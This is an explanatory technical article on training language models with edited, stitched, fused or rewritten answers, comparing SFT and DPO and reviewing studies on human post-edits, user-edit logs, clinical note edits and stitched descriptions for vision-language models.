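# Training language models on edited or stitched answers they did not write

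## The targets and the training methods

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. Then, in post-training, they train it on examples of good answers to questions and instructions. People can write those answers, or the model can write many and a filter can keep the good ones. Developers can also improve what the model wrote and train it on the improved text. They may correct one sentence, or join the good parts of several attempts into a new answer. The model then learns from an answer it never produced, which may be better than anything it would have written but may also rest on facts it has not learned.

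Suppose someone asks a model why the Moon has phases, and it writes this draft:

> The Moon circles the Earth about once a month. It shows phases because the Earth's shadow covers part of it. At full Moon it stands opposite the Sun in the sky.

The draft's middle sentence is false, and the other two are fine. The Moon's phases come from the changing angle at which people on Earth see its sunlit half, whereas the Earth's shadow causes lunar eclipses. A developer who wants to train on something better than this draft can choose from at least five possible targets, where the target is the text that training makes more likely.

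| Target | What it looks like here |
|---|---|
| Best whole sample | Ask the model the same question sixteen times and keep the best answer exactly as it stands. |
| Edited answer | "The Moon circles the Earth about once a month. It shows phases because we see a changing share of its sunlit half. At full Moon it stands opposite the Sun in the sky." |
| Stitched answer | "The Moon circles the Earth about once a month. Sunlight always lights half of it, and from here we see a changing share of that half. At full Moon it stands opposite the Sun in the sky." (The middle sentence comes from another draft.) |
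| Draft cut at the error and continued | "The Moon circles the Earth about once a month. It shows phases because we see a changing share of its sunlit half." The model then writes the rest afresh. |
| Complete rewrite | An astronomer's own answer, which shares no sentence with the draft and adds that the cycle takes 29.5 days. |

### How developers build each target

Keeping the best whole sample, which Lambert (2025) calls rejection sampling in the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is the cautious choice. *ActICL* (2026), a recipe for multimodal models that gather context over several calls before they answer, trains each model on its own attempts. It keeps 4,000 attempts per model, with at most two per query, and only those in which every call is valid and the answer gets full marks. The stated reason is that this keeps training "within the behavior that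 the backbone can already reach", where the backbone is the underlying model. The limitation is that there may be no correct answer to keep, as when all sixteen answers about the Moon give the Earth's shadow as the cause. This is common on hard problems. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that more than 80% of the groups of attempts at a set of Olympiad-level mathematics problems contained no correct solution at the start of training.

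An edited answer avoids this by changing only parts of the draft. The editor can be a person or a model. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected human edits of 14,461 model answers. It excluded answers that most annotators had rated "not helpful" because those would need rewriting from scratch, which seems a sensible line between an edit and a rewrite. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), three models each answered questions from a pool of 3,420, and a different model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, screened the answers. A DeepSeek model made limited local repairs where needed.

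Edits vary a good deal in how much they change. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, had the stronger model GPT-4-turbo minimally revise drafts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured the overlap between two texts as the number of distinct tokens (words or pieces of words) that both share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 43% between a draft and its revision, 39% between two separate Llama samples on the same prompt, and 24% between a Llama draft and a fresh GPT-4-turbo answer. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say that revision gives much the highest overlap. The difference is large compared with the fresh GPT-4-turbo answers but looks small compared with a second Llama sample, so these revisions changed much more than the one-phrase correction of the Moon answer did.

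Stitching causes a different problem where the pieces join. The stitched Moon answer reads smoothly enough, but it has lost the word "phases", which was in the other draft's opening sentence, so the reader has to work out that the middle sentence is the explanation. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) handles such problems by having a model repair incoherent parts of the assembled text and delete redundant ones. If only a fragment of a sentence is left, the model is told to return "Abstain".

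Other groups show a model all the candidates and ask it to write one new answer, a procedure that Khairi, Dsouza and colleagues call Fusion-of-N in *Making, Not Taking, the Best of N*. The result is new text rather than a patchwork, though its content comes from the candidates. The fusion prompt in *Thomson* (2026) forbids any mention of the candidates, because otherwise phrases such as "combining the best of both responses" appear in the answer, and a model trained on it would learn to talk about responses that no user ever saw. Merging can also add errors. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a pipeline that breaks answers into separate claims and merges claims back into running text. A perfectly faithful pipeline would have produced biographies that were 100% factual, but the actual figures were 94.4% with one model's data and 92.7% with another's. The researchers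 inspected 20 flawed biographies and blamed merging for five.

Cutting the draft at its first error makes sense when the later text depends on the mistake. The Moon answer doesn't need cutting, since its last sentence is true either way, but a calculation with a wrong third line usually does. In *InT* (short for Intervention Training), the model compares its own failed solution with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a single step to replace it. It can then continue in its own words. Yang and colleagues train the model on the draft up to the error plus the replacement step.

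A complete rewrite uses nothing from the draft. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a dataset of 5,386 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Experts wrote the better answer in 4,899 pairs (91%). A stronger model can write these answers for less money, as GPT-4-turbo did when it answered prompts without seeing Llama's draft.

### What imitation does with a target

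At each position in an answer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the prompt and on everything written so far. The software draws one token, appends it and repeats. Researchers call the model, seen as this whole system of probabilities, the policy, and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

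$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens before position $t$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to work with.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is plain imitation. It adjusts $\theta$ to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

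$\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of prompts and targets, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The sum covers only the answer's tokens, with the prompt as context. A token to which the model already gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 nats (natural-log units) to the loss, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training pushes up a target token's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so tokens the model was unlikely to write affect training much more than those it would have written anyway. In the edited Moon answer, most of the effect should come from the tokens just after "because".

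The false sentence does not appear in this loss. SFT makes "the Earth's shadow" less likely only indirectly, because the probabilities at each position must sum to one and raising the probability of the new wording leaves less for other wordings.

The sum also treats all tokens alike, whether or not an editor changed them. Wang and colleagues trained a model to edit a draft included in its prompt, and in a substantial fraction of cases it just copied the draft. They suspect that the token-by-token loss encourages copying, since human editors keep most of the early tokens and a copied draft therefore gets most of the target right. Some researchers respond by training only on the changed tokens.

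### What preference training does with a pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the draft as well as the correction. Its data are preference pairs, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gave the loss as:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\Big]$$

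The average now runs over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs. $\Delta_w$ is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability from its value under the reference model: $\Delta_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$. $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected answer. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model, normally from just before this training began. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant, often around 0.1. At the start, $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are both 0, so the loss is $-\log\frac{1}{2}$, about 0.69. If $\Delta_w - \Delta_l$ grows to 10 nats, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.31.

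The loss depends only on how much the corrected answer's log-probability changes relative to the draft's. If the corrected Moon answer gains 4 nats and the draft loses 6, the loss is the same as if the corrected answer loses 5 and the draft loses 15. In the second case, the model has become less likely to write the answer it was supposed to learn, which researchers call likelihood displacement.

The formula looks arbitrary until one sees where it comes from. Rafailov and colleagues start from a reward $r(x,y)$ that scores answers. They look for the policy with the highest average reward after subtracting $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the reference model, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In logarithms, the best policy $\pi^*$ is

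$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities sum to one. Turning this around gives the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta\,[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)]$. They then borrow the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a person prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels, and the DPO loss is what remains when one fits $\pi_\theta$ to the recorded preferences.

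Because the best policy includes $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, an edited answer that is less likely than the draft under the reference model needs a higher reward to compensate. Take a correction that is 6 nats less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, it needs a reward advantage of 0.6 before the best policy produces it as often as the draft, which in the Bradley–Terry model means people prefer it about 65% of the time. A heavy revision that is 50 nats less likely needs an advantage of 5, or a preference rate above 99%. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues saw something similar in their trained models. Training had raised the likelihood of the revisions relative to the original drafts, but the drafts were still more likely.

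DPO's standard recipe also assumes that both answers in a pair were sampled from the reference model, which isn't true of an edited answer. When the pairs come from elsewhere and the model that wrote them is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise running SFT on the preferred answers first and using the result as the reference model. This narrows the mismatch, and it also means the model is trained to imitate the targets before preference training starts.

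### How far a target is from the model

Text sampled from the current policy is on-policy, and text from any other source is off-policy, though some researchers use the terms more loosely. Lambert notes that in reinforcement learning, on-policy text must come from the exact current version of the model, whereas people who work on preference training also count text from the version they started with. Yang and colleagues call a solution more "on-policy" when the base model gives it a higher probability. Their usage makes the term a matter of degree, which suits edited and stitched answers because the model wrote part of them.

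*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) offers a way to identify which part of an edited answer is still the model's own. A state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each token is a choice the model makes in a state. The model reached every state up to the first change by itself, but none after it, even where the editor left the words alone. For example, the model wrote "At full Moon it stands opposite the Sun in the sky", but in the edited answer that sentence follows one the model did not write.

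Measuring the distance takes some care, because every long answer has a tiny probability. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens and gives each a probability of about 0.74, which costs 0.3 nats. The whole answer costs 60 nats, so its probability is $e^{-60}$, or roughly 1 in $10^{26}$. Yet it is a perfectly ordinary sample. Researchers therefore divide by length. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token is

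$$\text{NLL}(y \mid x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

and a higher value means text that the model expects less. The number says little alone. What helps is to set it beside the NLL of the model's own samples on the same prompt.

Even then, an average can hide a very unlikely token. If an editor changes one token in that 200-token answer, and the new token has a loss of 6 nats instead of 0.3, the average only rises from 0.30 to about 0.33. That average would look normal, though the model would have written the new token about once in 400 tries.

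### A better target or a reachable one

Editing and stitching can supply a target better than every sample on the prompts where sampling fails. However, the model may be unable to reproduce such a target, or may learn something else from it. For example, a model trained on the astronomer's figure of 29.5 days learns to mention it if it already has that fact stored. Otherwise, it might memorise the number or just pick up the habit of giving exact figures.

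Training on off-policy text does not always harm a model. Nie trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on solutions to school mathematics problems and raised its accuracy from 44.8% to 51.2%, while scores on two unrelated tests barely changed. A harsher run, with five passes over the data and a high learning rate, lowered accuracy to 42.0% and one of the unrelated scores from 43.6% to 36.4%. Because this run was meant to cause damage through training pressure, the experiment is better evidence that off-policy targets can be harmless than evidence of which targets are harmful.

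*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) comes closer to that question. After training without the preference pairs that were too difficult for it, the model had a lower NLL on its own answers to test prompts. The paper takes this, along with better separation of good answers from bad, as a sign of fewer hallucinations (invented facts). That inference seems weak, because a low NLL shows confidence, and a model can be confident and wrong.

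D'Oosterlinck and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same 32,000 prompts with different preferred answers and scored it on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Llama initially assigned low probability to both GPT-4-turbo's revisions and its fresh answers. Training on the fresh answers raised the score by 2.45 points with SFT and lowered it by 5.00 with DPO. Training on the revisions raised it by 0.65 with SFT, 0.55 with DPO, and 7.65 with a variant of DPO that explicitly raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. DPO did better, gaining 4.00 points, when the preferred answer was the better of two samples from Llama itself. Low likelihood alone therefore did not determine the outcome, and the choice of loss mattered about as much as the choice of target. The overall pattern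 is more reliable than the exact figures, because each figure is the best of 18 checkpoints, picked by the benchmark score itself, and DPO gained 5.05 points from the revisions on a later version of the same benchmark.

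## Learning from people's edits

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained on revisions written by a stronger model. People also correct what models write, often as part of their work. A translator repairs a machine translation, and a doctor fixes a draft clinical note. Developers collect such corrections by paying people to edit answers, by having people mark faults for a model to fix, or by logging the edits that users make anyway.

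### What each kind of collection costs

Paid editing takes the most labour. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues used more than 7,000 annotators. Some commented on how helpful an answer was, and others then edited the answer to fit the comments. Each correction therefore takes at least two people, but it comes with a written reason.

Meta used a lighter version for its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators compared two answers and could then improve the better one, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model what to fix. Some prompts therefore had three answers, ranked edited above chosen above rejected. Meta trained a reward model (a network that scores answers) on these rankings. The reward model then picked the best of 10 to 30 new samples per prompt, and Llama 3 was trained to imitate the picked answers. The edits thus influenced which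 answers Llama 3 learned from, without Llama 3 having to imitate the edits themselves. The paper mentions only chosen and rejected answers in the DPO stage, so it is unclear whether edited ones were used there. Meta also discarded pairs with similar answers, which may have removed some light edits.

Marking faults is easier than fixing them. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked four annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy". The model that wrote the answer then rewrote the disliked passages. Annotators needed 455 seconds for a pair of answers, compared with 419 seconds when they only chose the better one. The difference is small, probably because carefully reading two long answers takes most of the time either way. The marks varied between annotators,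 who hardly ever chose the same passages when they all marked the same 100 items. CH-Wang and colleagues attribute this to people not marking problems they would have acknowledged if asked, which is plausible but untested.

Researchers can collect edits from logs without using annotators. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) used a code editor extension that saved a programmer's file after every one-second pause. These files yielded 53,614 before-and-after pairs from 1,141 developers. Cleaning the data is difficult because the software has to work out which later lines came from which suggestion. In a hand-checked sample, it found 94.7% of the edits.

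The developers corrected surprisingly little. They abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes, and in 36% of cases they had written less than 5% of the final code themselves. A deleted suggestion is evidence that something was wrong, but it provides no better text to train on. When developers did make changes, it is often hard to tell why. About 56% of the saved versions changed what the code does, and a log does not show whether the suggestion was faulty or the developer had changed the plan.

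### A somewhat better answer is enough

People who edit for their own purposes usually stop when the text is good enough. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, built a theory for this situation. In round $t$ a learner receives a prompt $x_t$ and returns an answer $y_t$, and the user hands back an improved answer $\bar{y}_t$. The user has some reward $r$ in mind but never states it. The best possible answer, $y_t^*$, also stays hidden. The theory assumes that

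$$r(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - r(x_t,y_t) \;\ge\; \alpha\,\big[r(x_t,y_t^*) - r(x_t,y_t)\big] - \xi_t$$

The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the user reliably delivers. The slack $\xi_t$ allows for rounds in which the user delivers less than that or makes the text worse. Suppose the Moon draft is worth 4 points to the user, the corrected version 6, and the best possible answer 9. The edit gains two of the five missing points, so it satisfies the assumption without slack for any $\alpha$ up to 0.4. The learner does not need $\alpha$ or the point values.

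The guarantee limits regret, the average gap between the best answers and the ones the learner returned. Shivaswamy and Joachims analysed a simple learner that scores an answer as a weighted sum of its features. After each edit, it moves the weights towards the features of the edited text and away from those of the draft. Without slack, the bound on its regret after $T$ rounds is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the bound.

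Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, extended the result to any learner that ranks pairs of answers:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r(x_t,y_t^*) - r(x_t,y_t)\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t + \frac{L_T}{\alpha T}$$

Here $L_T$ is the total reward difference across the pairs that the learner ranked wrongly. Rearranging the assumption shows that the gap to the best answer is at most the gain from the edit plus the slack, all divided by $\alpha$. The learner always returns the answer it scores highest, so it scored the draft at least as high as the edit. So whenever the edit is a real improvement, the learner has ranked the pair wrongly, and the size of the mistake is exactly the gain from the edit. If the total of these mistakes grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the last term goes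 to zero, but the slack term may not. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and an average slack of 0.1, the bound never falls below 0.2.

This result is encouraging for anyone with a log of partial corrections, but language models only roughly meet its conditions. A model can't search all possible texts for its top-scoring answer, and Tucker and colleagues expect no comparable closed-form bound for deep networks. Their algorithm, CoRLL, samples one or more answers and returns the one with the highest reward implied by the DPO formula. It then collects the improved version and trains on the pair with DPO.

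They tested it on simulated users. For each task, they trained an "expert" model and defined an answer's true reward by how much more likely the expert was than the starting model to write it. In one simulation, the expert rewrote only the last few tokens of the draft. In another, it wrote five complete answers and returned the one that beat the draft by the smallest margin. With both kinds of feedback, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to summarise Reddit posts, even when the expert changed only the last five tokens. A 13-billion-parameter assistant also improved with both.

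Tucker and colleagues compared coactive feedback with ordinary preference pairs, in which the model writes both answers. GPT-4 judged the trained models against the starting model. The summariser won 67% of the time when trained on barely better answers and 56% when trained on ordinary pairs. The assistant won 59% and 54% of the time, respectively. The win rates hardly changed when the expert also returned answers worse than the draft, even though by late in training more than 35% of the summary pairs and 45% of the assistant pairs were in the wrong order as a result.

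The robustness to noise matters for real logs. The advantage over ordinary pairs is less certain, because the winning models trained on complete answers from a better model, while the others trained only on their own. Rewriting the last few tokens is closer to what an editor does, but the GPT-4 comparison did not include it.

### Translators' corrections as preferences

Translators have corrected machine output for years, and they call the result a post-edit. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) argues that post-edits solve a problem with preference data in translation, which is that people often disagree about which of two plausible translations is better. A post-editor changes the machine translation because it was not good enough, so the edited version is known to be the preferred one.

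They trained Tower-Base, a multilingual model, on 7,000 English–German and 9,290 English–Russian examples. They compared SFT on the post-edits, IPO, and IPO with an SFT term added to the loss. IPO is a variant of DPO that trains toward a fixed gap between the two log-probabilities rather than an ever wider one. The table gives scores from XCOMET-XL, an automatic metric for translation quality.

| Training | English–German | English–Russian |
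|---|---|---|
| None | 94.33 | 85.50 |
| SFT | 95.63 | 95.29 |
| IPO | 95.87 | 89.65 |
| IPO with an SFT term | 95.67 | 95.55 |
| SFT, then IPO | 95.87 | 95.62 |
| SFT, then IPO with an SFT term | 95.91 | 95.85 |

The post-edits themselves scored 95.55 and 95.29. SFT brought the model to about their level, and preference training after SFT took it slightly further.

The log-probabilities suggest why this order worked best. SFT made the post-edits more likely, but it also made the faulty machine translations more likely, although the model never trained on them. The two texts share most of their words, so raising the probability of one tends to raise that of the other. On the German data, IPO alone made the machine translations less likely, but it made the post-edits less likely too. A preference loss can also rank one text above another while both remain so unlikely that the model will write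 neither. When SFT came first, the German post-edits became more likely, and the preference stage then kept the probability of the machine translations near or below its starting point. On the German test set, the average per-token gap in log-probability between the post-edits and the machine translations was 0.05 nats before training, 0.07 after SFT, 0.13 after IPO and 0.16 after SFT followed by IPO.

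SFT mattered more where the starting model did the task poorly. On Russian, Tower-Base often translated its instructions instead of the sentence, so SFT had to teach it the task. On German, where it already translated well, IPO alone matched SFT followed by IPO on XCOMET-XL. The two also scored almost the same on a second metric, MetricX, when it was used without a reference text. The German results are stronger evidence for training on both texts in a pair than for any particular order. Berger and colleagues also used XCOMET-XL to decide when to stop training, and no people rated the translations.

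A larger follow-up found that preference losses helped less. In *Learning to Translate Ambiguous Terminology by Preference Optimization on Post-Edits*, Berger, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) collected 123,518 cases in which a translator had replaced one valid dictionary term with another. The word "transfer", for instance, has 27 German translations in the company's dictionary. SFT on the post-edits raised the share of correct terms from 36.1% to 53.7%, but the model still made the original system's exact mistake 34.4% of the time. Further training with imitation and preference losses, on whole sentences and on the terms separately, raised accuracy to 56.3%. The same training without any preference loss reached 55.8%, so most of this further gain came from imitation.

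*Tower+* (2025) also trained translation models with post-edits of an earlier system's output as preferred answers, together with other preference data. DPO improved translation little or not at all over SFT. Weighted preference optimization, which gives more weight to pairs that the current model is likely to write, worked better.

One reason for such results may be that edits become outdated as models improve. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation service at Amazon whose post-edits correct the output of older systems. A newer model already translates better than most of these post-edits, because the editors kept much of the old wording. The post-edits are still right about a few things, such as the company's preference for conversational Hindi over formal vocabulary. Training the newer model to imitate them would teach it the old faults along with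 the preferred style, and collecting fresh edits for every new model would cost too much.

Dhaipule and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on 24,000 old edits of English–Hindi translations, selected for style and punctuation, and measured how many of the model's translations passed all seven of their quality checks. SFT raised the pass rate by 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4, which is within the noise. Their own method raised it by 14.9 points. It lowers the probability of both the uncorrected translation and the edited one, the uncorrected one more strongly, and penalizes the model for becoming less likely to write its own original translation. A further penalty, applied token by token, limits how far the model's predictions drift. None of these parts did much alone, but the first two together gained 7.4 points. Professional translators confirmed the improvement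 on a smaller test set, where the pass rate rose by 13.8 points, but they also found that the share of translations passing the accuracy check fell by 3.5 points. A company might accept less accuracy in exchange for better style in product descriptions, but not in safety instructions.

### One edit, three training signals

A model can imitate an edited answer and also treat it as evidence that the user preferred it to the draft. The number of changes can also indicate how dissatisfied the user was, since someone who rewrites half an email was less satisfied than someone who fixes a comma. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) shows when a model should learn most from each of these signals.

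How well imitation works depends on how thorough the users are. Misra and colleagues assume that a user turns any draft into the ideal answer with probability at least $\gamma$. They prove that after one round of editing, the distribution of answers is at most $1-\gamma$ times as far from the ideal distribution as it was before. If the drafts start at a distance of 0.8, on a scale where 1 means no overlap, and $\gamma$ is 0.25, the edited answers may still be 0.6 away. SFT imitates the edited answers, so its guarantee includes this remaining error no matter how many edits it trains on.

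DPO learns from the direction of the edit, and its guarantee has no such floor. DPO needs more data when the logged pairs contain little information about the answers the trained model might give. The analysis also assumes that users change a text $y$ into $y'$ more often than $y'$ into $y$, in exact proportion to how much more likely $y'$ is under the ideal policy. Real editors have no reason to follow that ratio exactly.

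The third method trains a model to predict the editing cost and then optimises answers against the prediction. In theory, it outperforms the other two methods when costs follow a simple pattern, the original model already writes good answers fairly often, and conditions are poor for the other two. Misra and colleagues proved a bound for a cautious version but did not run it, because it is hard to implement.

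They tested the other two with another language model, Qwen3-32B, playing the user. This simulated user had hidden preferences about style, such as bullet points or a professional greeting. A "strong" user edited each draft to meet all of them, while a "weak" user edited it to meet only a random few. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the drafts for 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails. After training, the strong user edited the answers to 200 new prompts. The table gives the average amount of editing relative to answer length, so lower is better.

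| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

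Much as the theory predicts, SFT helped a lot on summaries when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. The results for DPO are harder to interpret. It did best or nearly best on emails, but on summaries with a strong user it left the model worse than no training did. Models trained with DPO, alone or with SFT, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers cut off the repetitions before scoring. Unstable training may therefore explain the bad summary result better than the edits do.

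Training on the sum of the two losses cut the editing of summaries by more than half compared with either loss alone. Imitation and preferences also worked better together in the first translation study. On emails, however, the combined loss did no better than DPO, and with weak edits it did much worse. The system in the last row tries all three trained models on live requests and gradually favours the one whose answers users edit least. Its largest shortfall from the best method in any column was 0.159, against 0.161 for the combined loss, so the two effectively tied on this measure.

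### Marked passages and stepwise rewrites

The log experiments use the editor's text as the training target. CH-Wang and colleagues instead had people judge the answers and the model rewrite them, hoping it could more easily learn to produce rewrites it had written itself. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct demanding questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Annotators marked 277 of its answers, disliking an average of 4.7 passages in each. Llama then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, and could adjust nearby wording to keep the text coherent. This produced 1,303 rewrite steps.

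Each chain of rewrites can supply preference pairs in several ways, such as by pairing the original with the final version or each version with the one before it. The researchers compared these with ordinary pairs, in which an annotator had chosen between two Llama answers. People judged the trained models against each other in 263 comparisons on 40 new prompts, and GPT-4 judged them in 2,898 comparisons on 138 prompts. Both sets of results are Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means expected odds of ten to one.

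| Training | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| SFT on the final rewrites | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Ordinary pairs | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original against first rewrite step | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original against final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise pairs, random subset | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise pairs | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

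SFT on the final rewrites had no visible effect, whereas preference training on the same rewrites, paired with the originals, gained more than 200 points. The size of the dataset may partly explain the difference, since 277 examples are very few for imitation.

Stepwise pairs scored 22 points higher than full rewrites, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons, but the difference is not statistically significant. A random subset of the stepwise pairs did about as well as the full set, so most of the extra pairs added little, even though marking passages yields about ten pairs in the time that ordinary comparison yields one.

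The lead over the model trained on ordinary pairs is larger, at 169 points (95% confidence interval 4 to 247), which corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. But that model started from the base model and used DPO, while all the other preference runs started from the SFT model and used a variant that tends to lower the probability of both answers. The different starting point probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because SFT had not improved the ratings by itself. It could explain some of it, since SFT made later preference training more effective in the Russian translation experiment.

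CH-Wang and colleagues also doubt whether every step is an improvement. If an annotator dislikes the formal tone of three paragraphs, the first rewrite leaves one casual paragraph beside two formal ones, and a reader might prefer the original. Training treats each version as better than the last, but the inconsistent intermediate versions may deserve a lower reward. DPO sometimes failed completely on the stepwise pairs, whose two answers are nearly identical.

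### When the editor knows more than the model

Logged human edits are risky to imitate because a human editor, unlike a model rewriting its own answer, can add information that the model neither knows nor has in its input. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, studied 30,000 visits for which a commercial tool had listened to the conversation and drafted the clinical note. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input did not support. For example, a doctor may have added a laboratory result that arrived later. Even if the result is correct, training a model to write it without seeing it teaches the model to invent results.

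The real notes are private, so Jeong and colleagues ran their experiment on public hospital records from 5,821 admissions. Three small models summarised each patient's stay, and GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the facts and style of the clinician's summary. SFT on these edits made the models' summaries more like the clinicians' but less true to the records, a loss that comparing them only with the clinicians' summaries would have missed. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a measure of medical terms shared with the clinicians' summaries rose from 0.25 to 0.38, while an accuracy rating on a scale from 1 to 5 fell from 3.39 to 1.94. The other two models' accuracy ratings fell by 0.18 and 0.97 points.

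To fix this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 compare every edit with the patient's earlier notes before training, and they restored the draft's wording wherever the notes did not support a change to the medical content. After SFT on these filtered answers, the models kept much of their improvement and lost little or no accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared the summaries for ten admissions and found the original model better grounded in the records than the one trained on raw edits in eight of them. The model trained on filtered edits did at least as well as the original in nine.

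The filter agreed with clinicians on 78% of the edits checked for one of the models. Removing more of the unsupported edits steadily improved accuracy, so even a rough filter seems worth having. Trying to remove individual doctors' stylistic habits as well had mixed results, and GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on what counts as personal only 52% of the time. The size of the original problem is less certain, because some notes are missing from the public records and a few facts probably looked unsupported when they weren't. The simulated editor also added details from the clinician's summary more systematically than a busy doctor would. SFT on the clinicians' complete summaries caused similar damage, but with an edited draft, a developer can reverse one bad change and keep the rest.

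## Joining the best parts of several answers

Stitching corrects an answer using segments from other attempts at the same prompt. If all the attempts come from the model in training, the model wrote every segment itself, though it might never have combined them that way. A doctor correcting a clinical note, by contrast, can add a fact the model never had. It is hard to tell which segments are good and whether they still make sense together.

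### From samples to a stitched answer

He, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations*, used stitching to stop a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, from describing things that are not in the picture. Their procedure works as follows:

1. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model in training, writes several descriptions of an image.
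2. It splits each description into short statements, such as "The time on the Big Ben is 3:30."
3. Software groups statements from different descriptions that concern the same thing. Two statements go together only if the model answers that they share a topic and both match the same region of the image.
4. The model turns each statement into a question ("What time is on the Big Ben?") and answers it several times, which adds candidates to the group.
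5. A larger model, LLaVA-NeXT-34B, checks each candidate as a yes-or-no question. The candidate's score is the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no".
6. Software takes one of the original descriptions as a template and replaces each statement with the highest-scoring candidate from its group.
7. LLaVA-1.5-7B rewrites the result so that it reads smoothly.

He and colleagues also build a deliberately poor description from the lowest-scoring candidates and train with DPO on the good and poor descriptions as a pair. SFT would need only the good description.

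The grouping is necessary because two descriptions rarely mention the same details in the same order. If the software replaced the third sentence of one with the third sentence of another, the result might leave out the clock and describe the bridge twice.

Smoothing is optional, but a segment from another answer often has the wrong pronoun or tone for its new place. Researchers who insert hints into a reasoning trace rewrite them in the model's own style for much the same reason. Fusion goes further, since the whole answer is new text. Khairi and colleagues first have the model briefly compare the candidates' strengths and weaknesses. In early trials they found it important to tell the model to discard the worst parts as well as keep the best. The prompt in *Thomson* omits the comparison and includes an instruction to follow only the formatting rules in the user's request, because the model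 otherwise copies the candidates' formatting.

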